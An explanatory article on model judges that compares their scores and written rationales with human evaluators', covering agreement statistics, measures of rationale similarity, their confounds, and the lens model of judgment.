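# Similarity between a model judge's written reasons and a human evaluator's: what it says about agreement and alignment

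## Model judges, their scores and their written reasons

A model judge is a language model that grades a text, or picks the better of two, in place of a human evaluator. The practice has spread because human grading is slow and expensive, while a judge can grade thousands of texts cheaply. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark for testing judges in seven languages, list benchmark rankings, data collection and preference learning (training a model on which of two answers people prefer) among the uses of judges. In education research, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, had seven models mark 30 emails that U.S. college students wrote in Chinese. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, used judges to evaluate product ideas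 that other AI systems had generated from patents.

Judges also supply rewards in training. The judge, often called a "generative reward model", writes an assessment of another model's answer, and training reinforces the answers the judge rates highly. Mittal and Arike (2026) warn in *C2-Faith* that when developers use judges to rank or filter models' reasoning, a fault the judge misses can pass unnoticed into later systems.

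*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual formats. A pointwise judge scores one text, say from 1 to 10, while a pairwise judge chooses between two. In reference-guided scoring, the judge also sees a reference answer, which helps with factual questions it might get wrong by itself. In each format, the output normally contains a verdict, which is the score or choice, and a rationale, which is a free-text reason for it. The guide's pointwise template asks for the reasoning before the score, while Hirota and colleagues' prompt asks for the score and then a brief reason. Language models generate text in order, so a judge given the second prompt has already produced its score when it starts writing the reason.

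Human evaluators can also give both a verdict and a rationale. If a model judge gives the same reasons as a human, readers may be tempted to infer that it probably scores as the human does, and perhaps by the same standards.

A model judge and a human evaluator can give similar reasons but different scores, as this invented example shows. A pupil has to explain why coastal towns have milder winters than inland ones, and writes, "The sea stores heat in summer and releases it slowly, and the coast is also nearer the equator." The teacher gives 2 out of 5, with the reason "Right about stored heat, but the equator claim is false." The judge gives 4 out of 5, with the reason "Correctly explains that the sea stores heat; the remark about the equator is wrong." Both reasons accept the point about stored heat and reject the one about the equator, yet the scores are two points apart.

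### How to measure agreement between verdicts

Agreement is how closely a judge's verdicts match a human's. The obvious measure, the percentage of verdicts that match, can be misleading. In a study by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators who compared pairs of responses for safety called 94.6% of the comparisons a tie. A judge that always answered "tie" without reading the responses would match them 94.6% of the time.

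Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the two raters match. Pe is the share on which they would match by chance if each kept their own overall frequencies of verdicts but assigned the verdicts at random. For the judge that always answers "tie", Po and Pe are both 0.946, so kappa is zero. If the teacher and the judge both pass 60 of 100 answers, both fail 20, and disagree on the other 20, with each passing ten that the other fails, then Po is 0.80, Pe is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative number. *PRIMEAPE* reports that the five strongest judges reached an average kappa of 0.28 with the human annotators and 0.46 with one another, so the judges had a good deal in common that they did not share with the humans.

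Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa, a standard statistic in automated essay scoring, charges for the size of the miss:

QWK = 1 − (Σ O·W) / (Σ E·W), with W = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

O is the number of times one rater gave score i and the other gave j, E is the number expected by chance, and k is the number of possible scores. On the 0–6 scale that Hua and colleagues used, a one-point disagreement has weight 1/36 and a three-point disagreement has weight 9/36.

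Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the disagreement observed and De is the disagreement expected by chance. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses squared differences for numerical scores, so Do is the average squared gap between two scores for the same item, and De is the average squared gap between any two scores in the whole pool. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents the coefficient as suitable for observers, judges or measuring instruments. It takes any number of raters and, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) stresses, can be calculated when scores are missing. Hirota and colleagues needed this because their experts skipped the later questions about an idea whenever it failed an earlier one.

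Rank correlation compares only the order in which two raters place the items. Spearman's ρ is calculated from ranks instead of scores. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau is the number of item pairs that the raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) computes both measures among the candidate answers to each query and then averages over queries, which makes sense if the judge's job is to pick the best candidate. Pearson's r instead uses the raw scores and measures how nearly they fall on a straight line.

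The choice matters more than one might expect. Suppose a teacher scores four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | all rank differences are 0 | 1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 1 − 1/3.5 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 1 − 1/3.43 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) | −0.23 |

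The same four essays show perfect agreement or agreement worse than chance, depending on the statistic. Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a benchmark to address this problem. They describe a hypothetical judge that marks 0.3 points too harshly on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with humans is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. Of the 54 real judges they tested, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or better.

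That human baseline, an average kappa of 0.801, is high because the annotators were checking answers against a known correct one. Agreement can be much lower on matters of taste or business sense. Alpha among the experts in Hirota and colleagues' study was often close to zero, and it fell to −0.28 for the technical validity of ideas in materials chemistry. No judge can agree closely with every member of a group that disagrees this much, so anyone claiming that a judge agrees with "humans" has to specify which ones.

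### Four relations that are easy to confuse

Agreement compares one verdict with another. Rationales bring in further comparisons, and discussions of judges often slide between them.

| What one compares | Name | In the coastal-town example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict with human's verdict | Agreement | Poor: 4 against 2 |
| Judge's rationale with human's rationale | Rationale similarity | High: same merit, same fault |
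| Judge's rationale with its own verdict | Self-consistency | Good: one merit and one slip can support a 4 |
| Judge's rationale with the process that produced its verdict | Faithfulness | Unknown: fluent English may have earned the 4 |

Measures of rationale similarity vary widely. Some measure overlap in wording, while *R-Align* (2026) checks whether a judge identified the reasons that determined the human expert's decision.

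A judge's rationale can coherently support a verdict that human annotators rejected. Mikhailov and colleagues tested self-consistency by showing people a judge's rationale, without the instruction or the two responses, and asking which response it favoured. Where the judge's verdict contradicted the human label, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human's from 2%. An automatic version of the test, in which a model infers the favoured response from the text, gave 65.8% over the full set of such verdicts, and the human check suggests that this is an underestimate.

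A model judge's reasons can also resemble a human's without being consistent with the judge's own verdict. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a judge trained with a reward for matching human reasons, but none for the right verdict, learns to give verdicts that contradict its reasoning. Multiplying the reward for reasons by a reward for the correct verdict avoids this problem, because good reasons then get no reward if the verdict is wrong.

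Faithfulness is the hardest of the four, because one side of the comparison is hidden. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, whether or not anyone finds it convincing. If the judge had written "4, because the sentence is fluent", and fluency was indeed what moved the score, the rationale would be faithful and most teachers would find it a bad reason. (Usage varies. Mittal and Arike apply "faithfulness" to whether the steps of a written argument follow from one another and whether any essential ones are missing, which a reader can check on the page.)

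Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by studying explanations people have written, which is very close to a judge that writes human-like rationales. Its output will tend to be plausible because human explanations were the target, but nothing in the procedure ties it to what the model did. They argue that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in testing its faithfulness. People need the explanation because they can't see how the model works, so they can only report whether it sounds right. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because these bring in expectations about what the model *should* have done.

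A human's rationale is such an expectation, so a close match to it is evidence that the model's rationale is plausible, but doesn't show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation might be faithful on some tasks or inputs and not on others, and they expect that a perfectly faithful explanation will probably never be found.

Many users of model judges want alignment, meaning that the judge applies the human evaluator's standards to new cases as well as to those already tested. Inferring this from matching scores relies on something like what Jacovi and Goldberg call the "model assumption", that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They identify it as an assumption behind other researchers' tests, without endorsing it. It is too strong for a judge and a teacher scoring a finite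 batch of essays. If the longer essays in the batch happen to be more accurate, a judge that rewards length and a teacher who rewards accuracy will agree on that batch, but they will disagree about a long essay full of errors.

### Three readings of "similar reasons predict agreement"

Even after the terms are defined, the claim that similar reasons go with similar scores can mean three things. The pattern could hold across items, across pairs of evaluators, or across judges.

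Hua and colleagues examined whether a judge's score is closer to a human's on the essays where their rationales are more similar. They grouped each judge's essays by whether its score differed from the human's by zero, one or two points, then compared the average similarity of the rationales in each group. If more similar rationales do go with closer scores, evaluators could use a mismatch in reasons to flag individual scores for a second look.

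Hirota and colleagues had a judge imitate individual experts by showing it examples of each expert's past scores. For each pair of experts who had scored the same ideas, they then measured how well the two experts agreed and how similar the judge's rationales were when it imitated each of them. The correlation between these two measures was r = 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation was near zero when the judge saw a mixture of experts' scores or only the scoring rubric. The judge wrote all of these rationales, and the analysis did not compare them with any that the experts wrote.

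The claim across judges is that models whose written reasons are more human-like on average also agree better with humans on average. This claim matters to someone choosing which model to use as a judge.

None of these implies the others, and they can even conflict. Suppose judge P matches a teacher's score on 40 essays out of 100, and its reasons have an average similarity to the teacher's of 0.65 on those essays and 0.60 on the rest. Judge Q matches on 80, with similarities of 0.50 and 0.45. For each judge, the reasons are more similar when the scores match. Yet P's overall similarity is 0.62 and Q's is 0.49, so the judge with the more human-like reasons matches the teacher's score half as often. A writing style closer to the teacher's would be enough to produce P's higher similarity.

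Hua and colleagues conclude that models with stronger score agreement tend to write rationales closer to the human's, but their figures provide little support for this across judges. GPT-4o had the highest agreement with the human rater who wrote rationales, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, and an average rationale similarity of about 0.45 on the essays where the scores matched. OpenAI's o1 had a lower kappa of 0.66 but a higher similarity of about 0.60. Across all seven models, the Spearman correlation between the two measures is −0.11, which is effectively no relationship for a sample of that size.

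The pattern across judges seems to hold in *PRIMEAPE*, at least for one measure. Among its twelve judges, those whose rationales covered more of the human's reasons also more often wrote rationales that implied the human's verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Some of that correlation may come from the method, since the same kind of automatic inference from the same rationales produced both numbers. Even a correlation free of this problem could arise simply because stronger models both write and score better. In that case, we might learn nothing about the score on a particular item from the similarity of its rationale to the human's.

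The pattern across pairs of evaluators can hold even when the judge mispredicts every evaluator's score. For example, two strict experts might both give an idea a 2, while a judge imitating each in turn gives it a 4 both times, for nearly identical reasons. The experts agree and the judge's rationales match, as the claim predicts, but both of the judge's scores are two points too high.

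## How the similarity of two written reasons is measured

Any claim that two evaluators gave similar reasons depends on some way of turning two pieces of prose into a number. The common measures can disagree about which of two texts is closer to a third. Suppose a teacher and two judges comment on a pupil's argument that the sea keeps coastal towns mild by storing heat:

- Teacher: "The heat argument is convincing"
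- Judge 1: "The heat argument is unconvincing"
- Judge 2: "Persuasive point about warmth"

Judge 1 comments on the same feature as the teacher but has the opposite opinion of it. Judge 2 makes the teacher's point in other words. A good measure of similarity should rate Judge 2's reason as closer to the teacher's.

### Overlap in wording

The simplest measures count shared pieces of text. One of them, chrF, comes from machine translation and uses runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives the formula:

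chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

P (precision) is the share of the new text's character runs that also occur in the reference text. R (recall) is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the new text. Both are averages over the six lengths, and the usual setting, β = 2, gives more weight to recall. A later version, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *ParsTranslit* (2025) notes that chrF++ tracks human ratings of translations more closely than chrF does.

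chrF++ is badly wrong about these three comments. With the teacher's comment as the reference, Judge 1 scores 0.85 because it repeats four of the teacher's five words and adds two letters to the fifth. Judge 2 scores 0.09 because it shares no word with the teacher's comment and no run of more than two characters.

### Sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

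cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because the vectors can reflect meaning as well as spelling, two texts with no words in common can still score highly.

Meaning includes a lot besides opinion, however. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, imagine an ideal embedding that keeps the thing a researcher wants to measure (c) apart from everything else, such as topic, style and length (z). The cosine then becomes:

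cos = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) · √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

If z is much larger than c, the result mostly reflects z. For the teacher and the two judges, suppose the first number in each vector represents the writer's opinion of the heat argument and the other two represent topic and wording. If the teacher's vector is (1, 3, 0), Judge 1's is (−1, 3, 0) and Judge 2's is (1, 1.8, 2.4), the cosine with the teacher is 8/10 = 0.80 for Judge 1 and 6.4/10 = 0.64 for Judge 2. Judge 1 has the opposite opinion from the teacher but gets the higher score, even though the embedding recorded all three opinions correctly.

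Real embeddings can make the same mistake. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a widely used embedding model, to compare sentences with "Global warming is real." "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than the 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real." Further training on negated and hedged sentences partly fixed the problem, lowering the first score to 0.39 and raising the second to 0.85. The model's average on general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1.

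Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined how much of the problem is due to wording. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's examples, vocabulary overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful rewrites. For texts like these, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful rewrite did in 13 of 18 combinations of embedding set-up and task. Two instructions that were identical except that one began "Withhold the study drug" and the other "Administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

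The picture changed when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best set-ups then gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time, although the one in a live system that Frias audited was close to chance. Some embeddings do register the difference in opinion, then, but in ordinary writing the difference in wording swamps it. (Frias's sets were small, with ten pairs of each type and one annotator, and they contained instructions rather than rationales.)

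Cosine similarity works better for coarser questions, such as whether two solutions use the same approach. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) put this question to a model judge for pairs of solutions to 60 competition maths problems. The judge agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9% of pairs. The test used only pairs from the top and bottom thirds of the cosine range, leaving out the middle third, where mistakes are most likely.

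In other cases cosine similarity does worse than counting words. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models guess the official reasons for 15 Romanian law proposals. A model judge rated three of the models at about 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the official reasons and the other three at 3.8 to 4.0. The proportion of shared words was also higher for the first three (0.41 to 0.44) than for the other three (0.32 to 0.33). Average cosine similarity didn't separate the two groups, and the model with the best score for covering the official arguments had the lowest cosine.

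### Entailment models

An entailment model, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Mikhailov and colleagues derive three measures from these probabilities:

| Measure | Premise | Hypothesis | What they average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Human's full rationale | Each sentence of the judge's | Probability of entailment |
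| Contradiction | Human's full rationale | Each sentence of the judge's | Probability of contradiction |
| Coverage | Judge's full rationale | Each sentence of the human's | Probability of entailment |

If a teacher gives two reasons in two sentences and the judge gives only one of them, perfect matching would produce a support score of 1 and a coverage score of 0.5. If the judge gives both reasons and adds two of its own, support is 0.5 and coverage is 1. Neither measure reliably counts partial matches, so if the teacher puts two reasons in one sentence and the judge gives only one of them, the measures may find no match. A stricter method splits both rationales into separate reasons, then matches them one to one.

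Entailment suits the invented trio well because it treats contradiction as a separate outcome. An accurate model should find that the teacher's comment contradicts Judge 1's and roughly implies Judge 2's. But entailment models aren't always accurate. Frias used one to tell faithful rewrites from altered ones, and it ranked them correctly 83% of the time on the first set of texts but only 53% on a second set from a separate writing session, where guessing would give 50%. Mikhailov and colleagues used human readers to check only the recovery of verdicts, not support, contradiction or coverage.

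### Categories assigned by annotators

People can also read the rationales and label the kind of reason in each. In *A Nurse is Blue and Elephant is Rugby*, Yehudai, Karidi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations of answers to questions such as "If a doctor were a color, what color would it be?" Two raters sorted the human explanations into seven categories, including perceptual similarity and word association, with moderate to good agreement (kappa 0.62). The researchers then trained a classifier to label models' explanations. Its accuracy on human explanations was 60.1%.

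Other schemes describe the form of an argument. Andersson and Wang (2026), in *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, coded 120 explanations by whether the conclusion came first or last, whether the text referred to the specific input, and whether it compared the answer with alternatives.

Categories are much less sensitive to wording than overlap or cosine, but they are coarse. All three comments would fit under "quality of the scientific argument", so Judge 1 and Judge 2 would both match the teacher perfectly. The scheme would need another label for whether a comment is favourable.

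Some matches will also happen by chance. In the data Yehudai and colleagues used, one category accounted for 46.1% of human explanations, so two explanations picked at random would both fall into it about 21% of the time. Their main finding was that models and people used a similar overall mix of categories, which could be true even if their reasons differed on every item.

### Which measures agree with experts?

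*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 automated methods against experts' views of which texts express similar ideas. The texts were comments on pupils' work by teachers and language models. In one dataset, 11 maths teachers and two models commented on transcripts of four lessons. In the other, 32 English teachers and four models gave feedback on 18 essays. The comments averaged about 140 words. The study didn't collect scores to go with them, so it can't show whether evaluators who express similar ideas also reach similar verdicts.

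People find it hard to score the similarity of two texts consistently, so Nam and colleagues instead showed experts three comments on the same piece of work and asked them to pick the one whose ideas differed most, ignoring style, tone and length. Ten maths educators made 640 of these choices, and seven English teachers made 458.

Model judges did the same task, answering five times for each set of three. The other methods could only give a similarity for each pair, so the researchers converted these into probabilities. The probability that comment A is the odd one out is the similarity between B and C, divided by the sum of all three similarities. They then measured how far each method's probabilities (q) were from the distribution of experts' choices (p), using the Hellinger distance:

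H = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

This is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

| Method | Maths comments | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all three | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| BLEU (shared runs of up to four words) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings from GPT-2 XL | 0.653 | 0.481 |
| Embeddings from OpenAI's ada | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| LDA topic model | 0.639 | 0.476 |
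| BERTopic topic model | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

Topic models, which represent each text as a mixture of themes found across the collection, did slightly better than chance in three of the four cases. The embeddings barely differed from chance, and GPT-4.1 was clearly the best on both datasets.

However, the conversion formula causes part of this gap. If the three cosines are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, which is nearly an even guess even though one cosine is clearly the highest. Nam and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 for pairwise similarity scores and converted them in the same way. Its distance rose to 0.624 on maths, no better than BERTopic, and to 0.452 on essays, no better than BLEU. Much of the judge's lead therefore comes from answering the odd-one-out question directly.

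The formula probably isn't the whole explanation. One way of adjusting the embeddings brought the best of them down to 0.415 on essay feedback, much closer to GPT-4.1. But on the maths comments, removing the directions in which embeddings vary most left all 16 embedding models worse than an even guess, at 0.665 to 0.699.

On the maths comments, GPT-4.1 matched the experts' majority choice in just over 70% of the cases that experts found easy, but in fewer than half of the hard ones, where guessing would match a third of the time. Nam and colleagues recommend using model judges to sort comments before human review, not to replace it. They also leave open whether model judges are equally good at comparing texts that models wrote, which matters when the rationales come from other model judges.

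A model judge seems less likely than a cosine measure to confuse opposites. In *RFCLLM* (2026), a test of how well models understand network protocols, a cosine measure with a cut-off of 0.6 accepted "Disconnected" as equivalent to "Connected", while a model judge rejected it.

### What else makes two rationales look alike

Even by a good measure, two rationales can be similar without reflecting shared standards, because both describe the same item and may repeat phrases from the same rubric. Two comments on the coastal-town answer will probably mention the sea, heat and winter, whether they praise the answer or criticize it.

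One control is to compare real pairs with shuffled ones, such as the teacher's comment on essay 7 and the judge's comment on essay 12. If real pairs average 0.62 and shuffled pairs 0.55, only 0.07 of the similarity is specific to the essay. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) includes shuffled pairs as a control when studying the embeddings of synonyms and antonyms.

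Shuffling accounts for rubric phrases and habits of style, which turn up in every pair, but not for the content of the essay, which only the real pairs share. Li and colleagues propose a method that could help. A language model rewrites a text to remove the quality of interest while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten version's score from the original's. For rationales, the model would rewrite the judge's comment as a neutral description of the essay, and the researcher would check how much closer the original is to the teacher's comment than the rewrite is.

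Style is a particular problem when comparing judges with one another. Andersson and Wang collected 240 explanations of software tasks from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.609, and some reached about 0.95. Style also affects comparisons with humans, since a judge that writes like the teacher gets a higher similarity score on every essay.

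Writing style could have a large effect on similarity scores. Nam and colleagues took two maths comments with unusually low scores and rewrote them more formally, keeping the content the same. Similarity rose by between 17% and 82% across five embedding models, but changed by 5% or less for two model judges. Because the test used only two comments, it shows that the effect exists but not its typical size. Li and colleagues suggest rewriting all texts to a standard length, structure and tone before comparing them, though this could change the reasons themselves.

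Length matters most for coverage, because a judge that lists every possible strength and weakness will cover almost anything a teacher might say. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges about each criterion separately instead of all at once, the average rationale grew from 33 to 65 words. Coverage rose slightly, from 29.4% to 31.1%, while support fell from 22.5% to 12.7%. Other things also changed between the two set-ups, but these results are a good reason to report support alongside coverage, or to set a word limit.

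The most serious confound is the verdict. If a teacher and a judge both write "Response A is better", their rationales are similar because their verdicts agree, so any correlation between similarity and agreement is partly circular. In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, average cosine similarity to the human's rationale was 62% when the judge's verdict was right and 54% when it was wrong, but we can't tell from this measure how much of the difference comes from the reasons.

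One remedy is to mask the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues first removed explicit labels such as "Evaluation: B", which changed very little. They then deleted every sentence containing a word like "better", "preferred" or "equally". An entailment model could still recover the human's verdict from 71.1% of human rationales (averaged equally over the three possible verdicts), compared with 82.7% before masking. This stronger mask is also crude, because it deletes real reasons such as "better sentence structure" but keeps "Response B is more natural". Masking can probably never remove the verdict completely, because a reason usually counts for or against something, and a reader can add up the reasons.

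Another control is to compare only rationales with equal scores. This also keeps essay quality from creating a misleading link between similarity and agreement. Hua and colleagues observed that models' rationales varied more for low-scoring essays than for high-scoring ones. If a judge also agrees with the teacher more often about good essays, similarity and agreement will rise together even if the judge's reasons are unrelated to the teacher's. Hua and colleagues grouped essays by the difference between the two scores, which doesn't prevent this because two scores of 1 and two scores of 5 end up in the same group.

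Researchers could combine this control with shuffling by taking all the essays that both the teacher and the judge scored 3 and comparing the real pairs of rationales with pairs shuffled within that set. Every pair then has the same two scores, so the scores can't explain any extra similarity in the real pairs. Because the two evaluators agree on every essay in the set, the researchers would still have to test whether this extra similarity predicts agreement on other essays.

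## Why the same reasons can lead to different scores

A written reason usually names a few merits and faults. It rarely includes how much each one counted, or how good an answer must be to earn a 4 instead of a 3. Two evaluators can therefore give the same reasons but different scores, and measuring the similarity of their reasons more accurately would not change this. Conversely, evaluators who care about different qualities will often give similar scores if those qualities tend to occur together.

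### Same reasons, different weights

Different weights could explain the coastal-town example, where the teacher gave 2 out of 5 and the judge gave 4 for much the same reasons. Suppose both start from 5 and take off 2 points if the answer doesn't mention stored heat. For a false claim, the teacher takes off 3 points and the judge takes off 1.

| Answer | Teacher | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explains stored heat, no false claim | 5 | 5 |
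| Omits stored heat, no false claim | 3 | 3 |
| Explains stored heat, makes a false claim | 2 | 4 |
| Omits stored heat, makes a false claim | 0 | 2 |

The two could write identical comments on all four answers, yet their scores differ by two points whenever an answer contains a false claim. Their scores still have a correlation of 0.87, so scores can be highly correlated even when one evaluator deducts three times as many points as the other for the same fault.

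Psychologists have long used a framework called the lens model to describe evaluators in terms of features and weights. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik's work on visual perception. People often can't observe what they are judging, such as a patient's intelligence or tomorrow's weather, so they infer it from features they can observe.

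Kenneth Hammond was the first to use the model outside perception, as Dhami and Mumpower (2018) recount in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to Rorschach inkblots. For each clinician, Hammond ran a regression on half of the patients to find the weights on four features that best reproduced the clinician's estimates, then used those weights to predict the estimates for the other half. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, so a weighted sum of the four features described the typical clinician's estimates well.

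In another early study, clinicians judged patients' responses to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond had no record of the true responses, so he compared the regression for a medical clinician with that for a psychologist. Comparing a model judge with a teacher is often the same kind of problem, because many essays have no correct score apart from the ones people give them.

Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published an equation for the lens model in 1964, and Tucker rewrote it the same year in the form below. It originally related a person's judgments to the truth, but it works equally well for two people, as Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) explain in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*. A researcher fits one regression to each person's scores, using the same list of features for both. Then:

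r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

- r is the correlation between the two raters' scores.
- G is the correlation between the scores that the two regressions predict. It is 1 if the raters give the features the same relative weights.
- R₁ and R₂ are the correlations between each rater's actual scores and the predictions of that rater's own regression.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the differences between actual and predicted scores.

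The equation has two terms because regression leftovers are uncorrelated with the features, and so with both sets of predictions. Two raters' scores can therefore correlate only through their predictions (the first term) or their leftovers (the second). If each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of R and the leftovers have a standard deviation of √(1 − R²).

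Both raters in the table above follow their own rules exactly, so R₁ and R₂ are 1, the second term is zero, and r equals G, which is 0.87. Doherty and colleagues note that G is typically high in lens model research. One reason is that features are often correlated, so quite different weights can produce similar totals.

R₁ and R₂ matter because people don't apply their standards with perfect consistency. In a hiring study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 insurance agency managers each rated 200 profiles, and their values of R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Even if two of the managers had exactly the same weights, their ratings could correlate at no more than 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, unless their leftovers were also related. They might well give the same reasons when asked and still disagree about many of the applicants.

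A consistent rater can still have a low R if they use a feature that the researcher left out, or a rule that a weighted sum can't capture, such as ignoring style whenever the facts are wrong. If both raters do this, C will be positive. Asking each rater to score some items twice helps separate inconsistency from a missing feature.

### Same weights, different cut-offs

Now suppose the teacher and the judge have identical weights. Both work out a total from 0 to 100, with accuracy counting for 70% and clarity for 30%, and both apply this rule without error. They differ only in how they turn the total into a score:

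| Total | Teacher's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–49 | 2 | 3 |
| 50–69 | 3 | 4 |
| 70–89 | 4 | 5 |

An essay with 80 for accuracy and 40 for clarity gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68. The teacher gives it a 3 and the judge gives it a 4, though both might write "Accurate but hard to follow." The judge scores every essay in this range one point higher than the teacher does, so their scores have a correlation of exactly 1 but never match.

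The lens model equation gives the same answer. G is 1 because both raters use the same weights. Converting totals into whole-number scores creates residuals, but these are identical for both raters, so C is also 1. Both raters also have the same R, so r = R² + (1 − R²) = 1.

The equation doesn't capture the one-point gap because it uses only correlations. Doherty and colleagues point to a later version by Stewart and Lusk that includes differences between averages. Rationales probably won't reveal the gap either, since few people write down where they draw the line between a 3 and a 4.

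A difference in cut-offs is easy to fix once someone has found it. Subtracting one point from each of the judge's scores makes the two evaluators agree on every essay. This doesn't work when the weights differ. In the coastal-town table, subtracting a point would leave the judge's scores one point below the human's on the two answers without a false claim and one point above on the other two.

If the teacher gives an answer a 2 and the model gives it a 4, the teacher may be harsher about false claims or stricter about everything. We can't tell which from one answer, but we can by comparing their scores on answers with no false claims, because only a generally stricter teacher would also mark those lower.

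### Different reasons, similar scores

In the next case, the teacher scores five essays only on accuracy and the judge scores them only on vocabulary:

| Essay | Teacher (accuracy) | Judge (vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Accuracy and vocabulary have a correlation of 0.8 in these essays, so the teacher's and the judge's scores do too. In the equation, R₁ and R₂ are 1 and G is 0.8. Yet the teacher writes comments like "Gets most of the causes right" and the judge writes "Uses a wide range of words", so they share no reasons. They also give essay E the same score, which is one more exact match than there was between the two evaluators with identical weights but different cut-offs.

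Judgment researchers call it "false agreement" when evaluators reach the same judgments using different criteria. A model judge that rewards length and a teacher who rewards accuracy will agree only as long as the longer answers are also the more accurate ones. In "false disagreement", evaluators share the same standards but apply them inconsistently and so reach different judgments, as might happen with two of the insurance managers.

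Rationales can still be useful. A reader could tell from the comments about accuracy and vocabulary that the high correlation might not last, but not from the scores alone. Rationales are more informative about which features an evaluator considers than about how the evaluator weights them, and least informative about the evaluator's cut-offs and consistency.

### What happens when people explain their verdicts

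The examples so far are invented, and real evaluators may seldom be so extreme. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline, with no model judge involved. People labelled pairs of sentences "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral", as an entailment model does, and explained their choices. Each label is a verdict with a written reason, though it isn't a grade.

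The explanations came from two existing datasets. VariErr has 1,933 explanations for 500 items, all labelled by the same four annotators. LiveNLI has 1,404 explanations for 122 items, from a larger pool of crowdworkers. For LiveNLI, Hong and colleagues focused on the four workers who had the most items in common (115).

A trained annotator then sorted every explanation using LiTEx, a scheme with eight categories. Six cover reasons based on the text:

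- coreference (which words refer to the same thing)
- syntax
- word meaning
- pragmatics
- logical conflict
- absence of mention

The other two categories are factual knowledge and inferences from general knowledge. A second annotator independently sorted 100 explanations from each dataset, and agreement with the first annotator was high (kappa 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr).

The table shows how similar the explanations were at each level of agreement about the label. "Same category" is the share of explanation pairs in the same LiTEx category, and the cosines are multiplied by 100.

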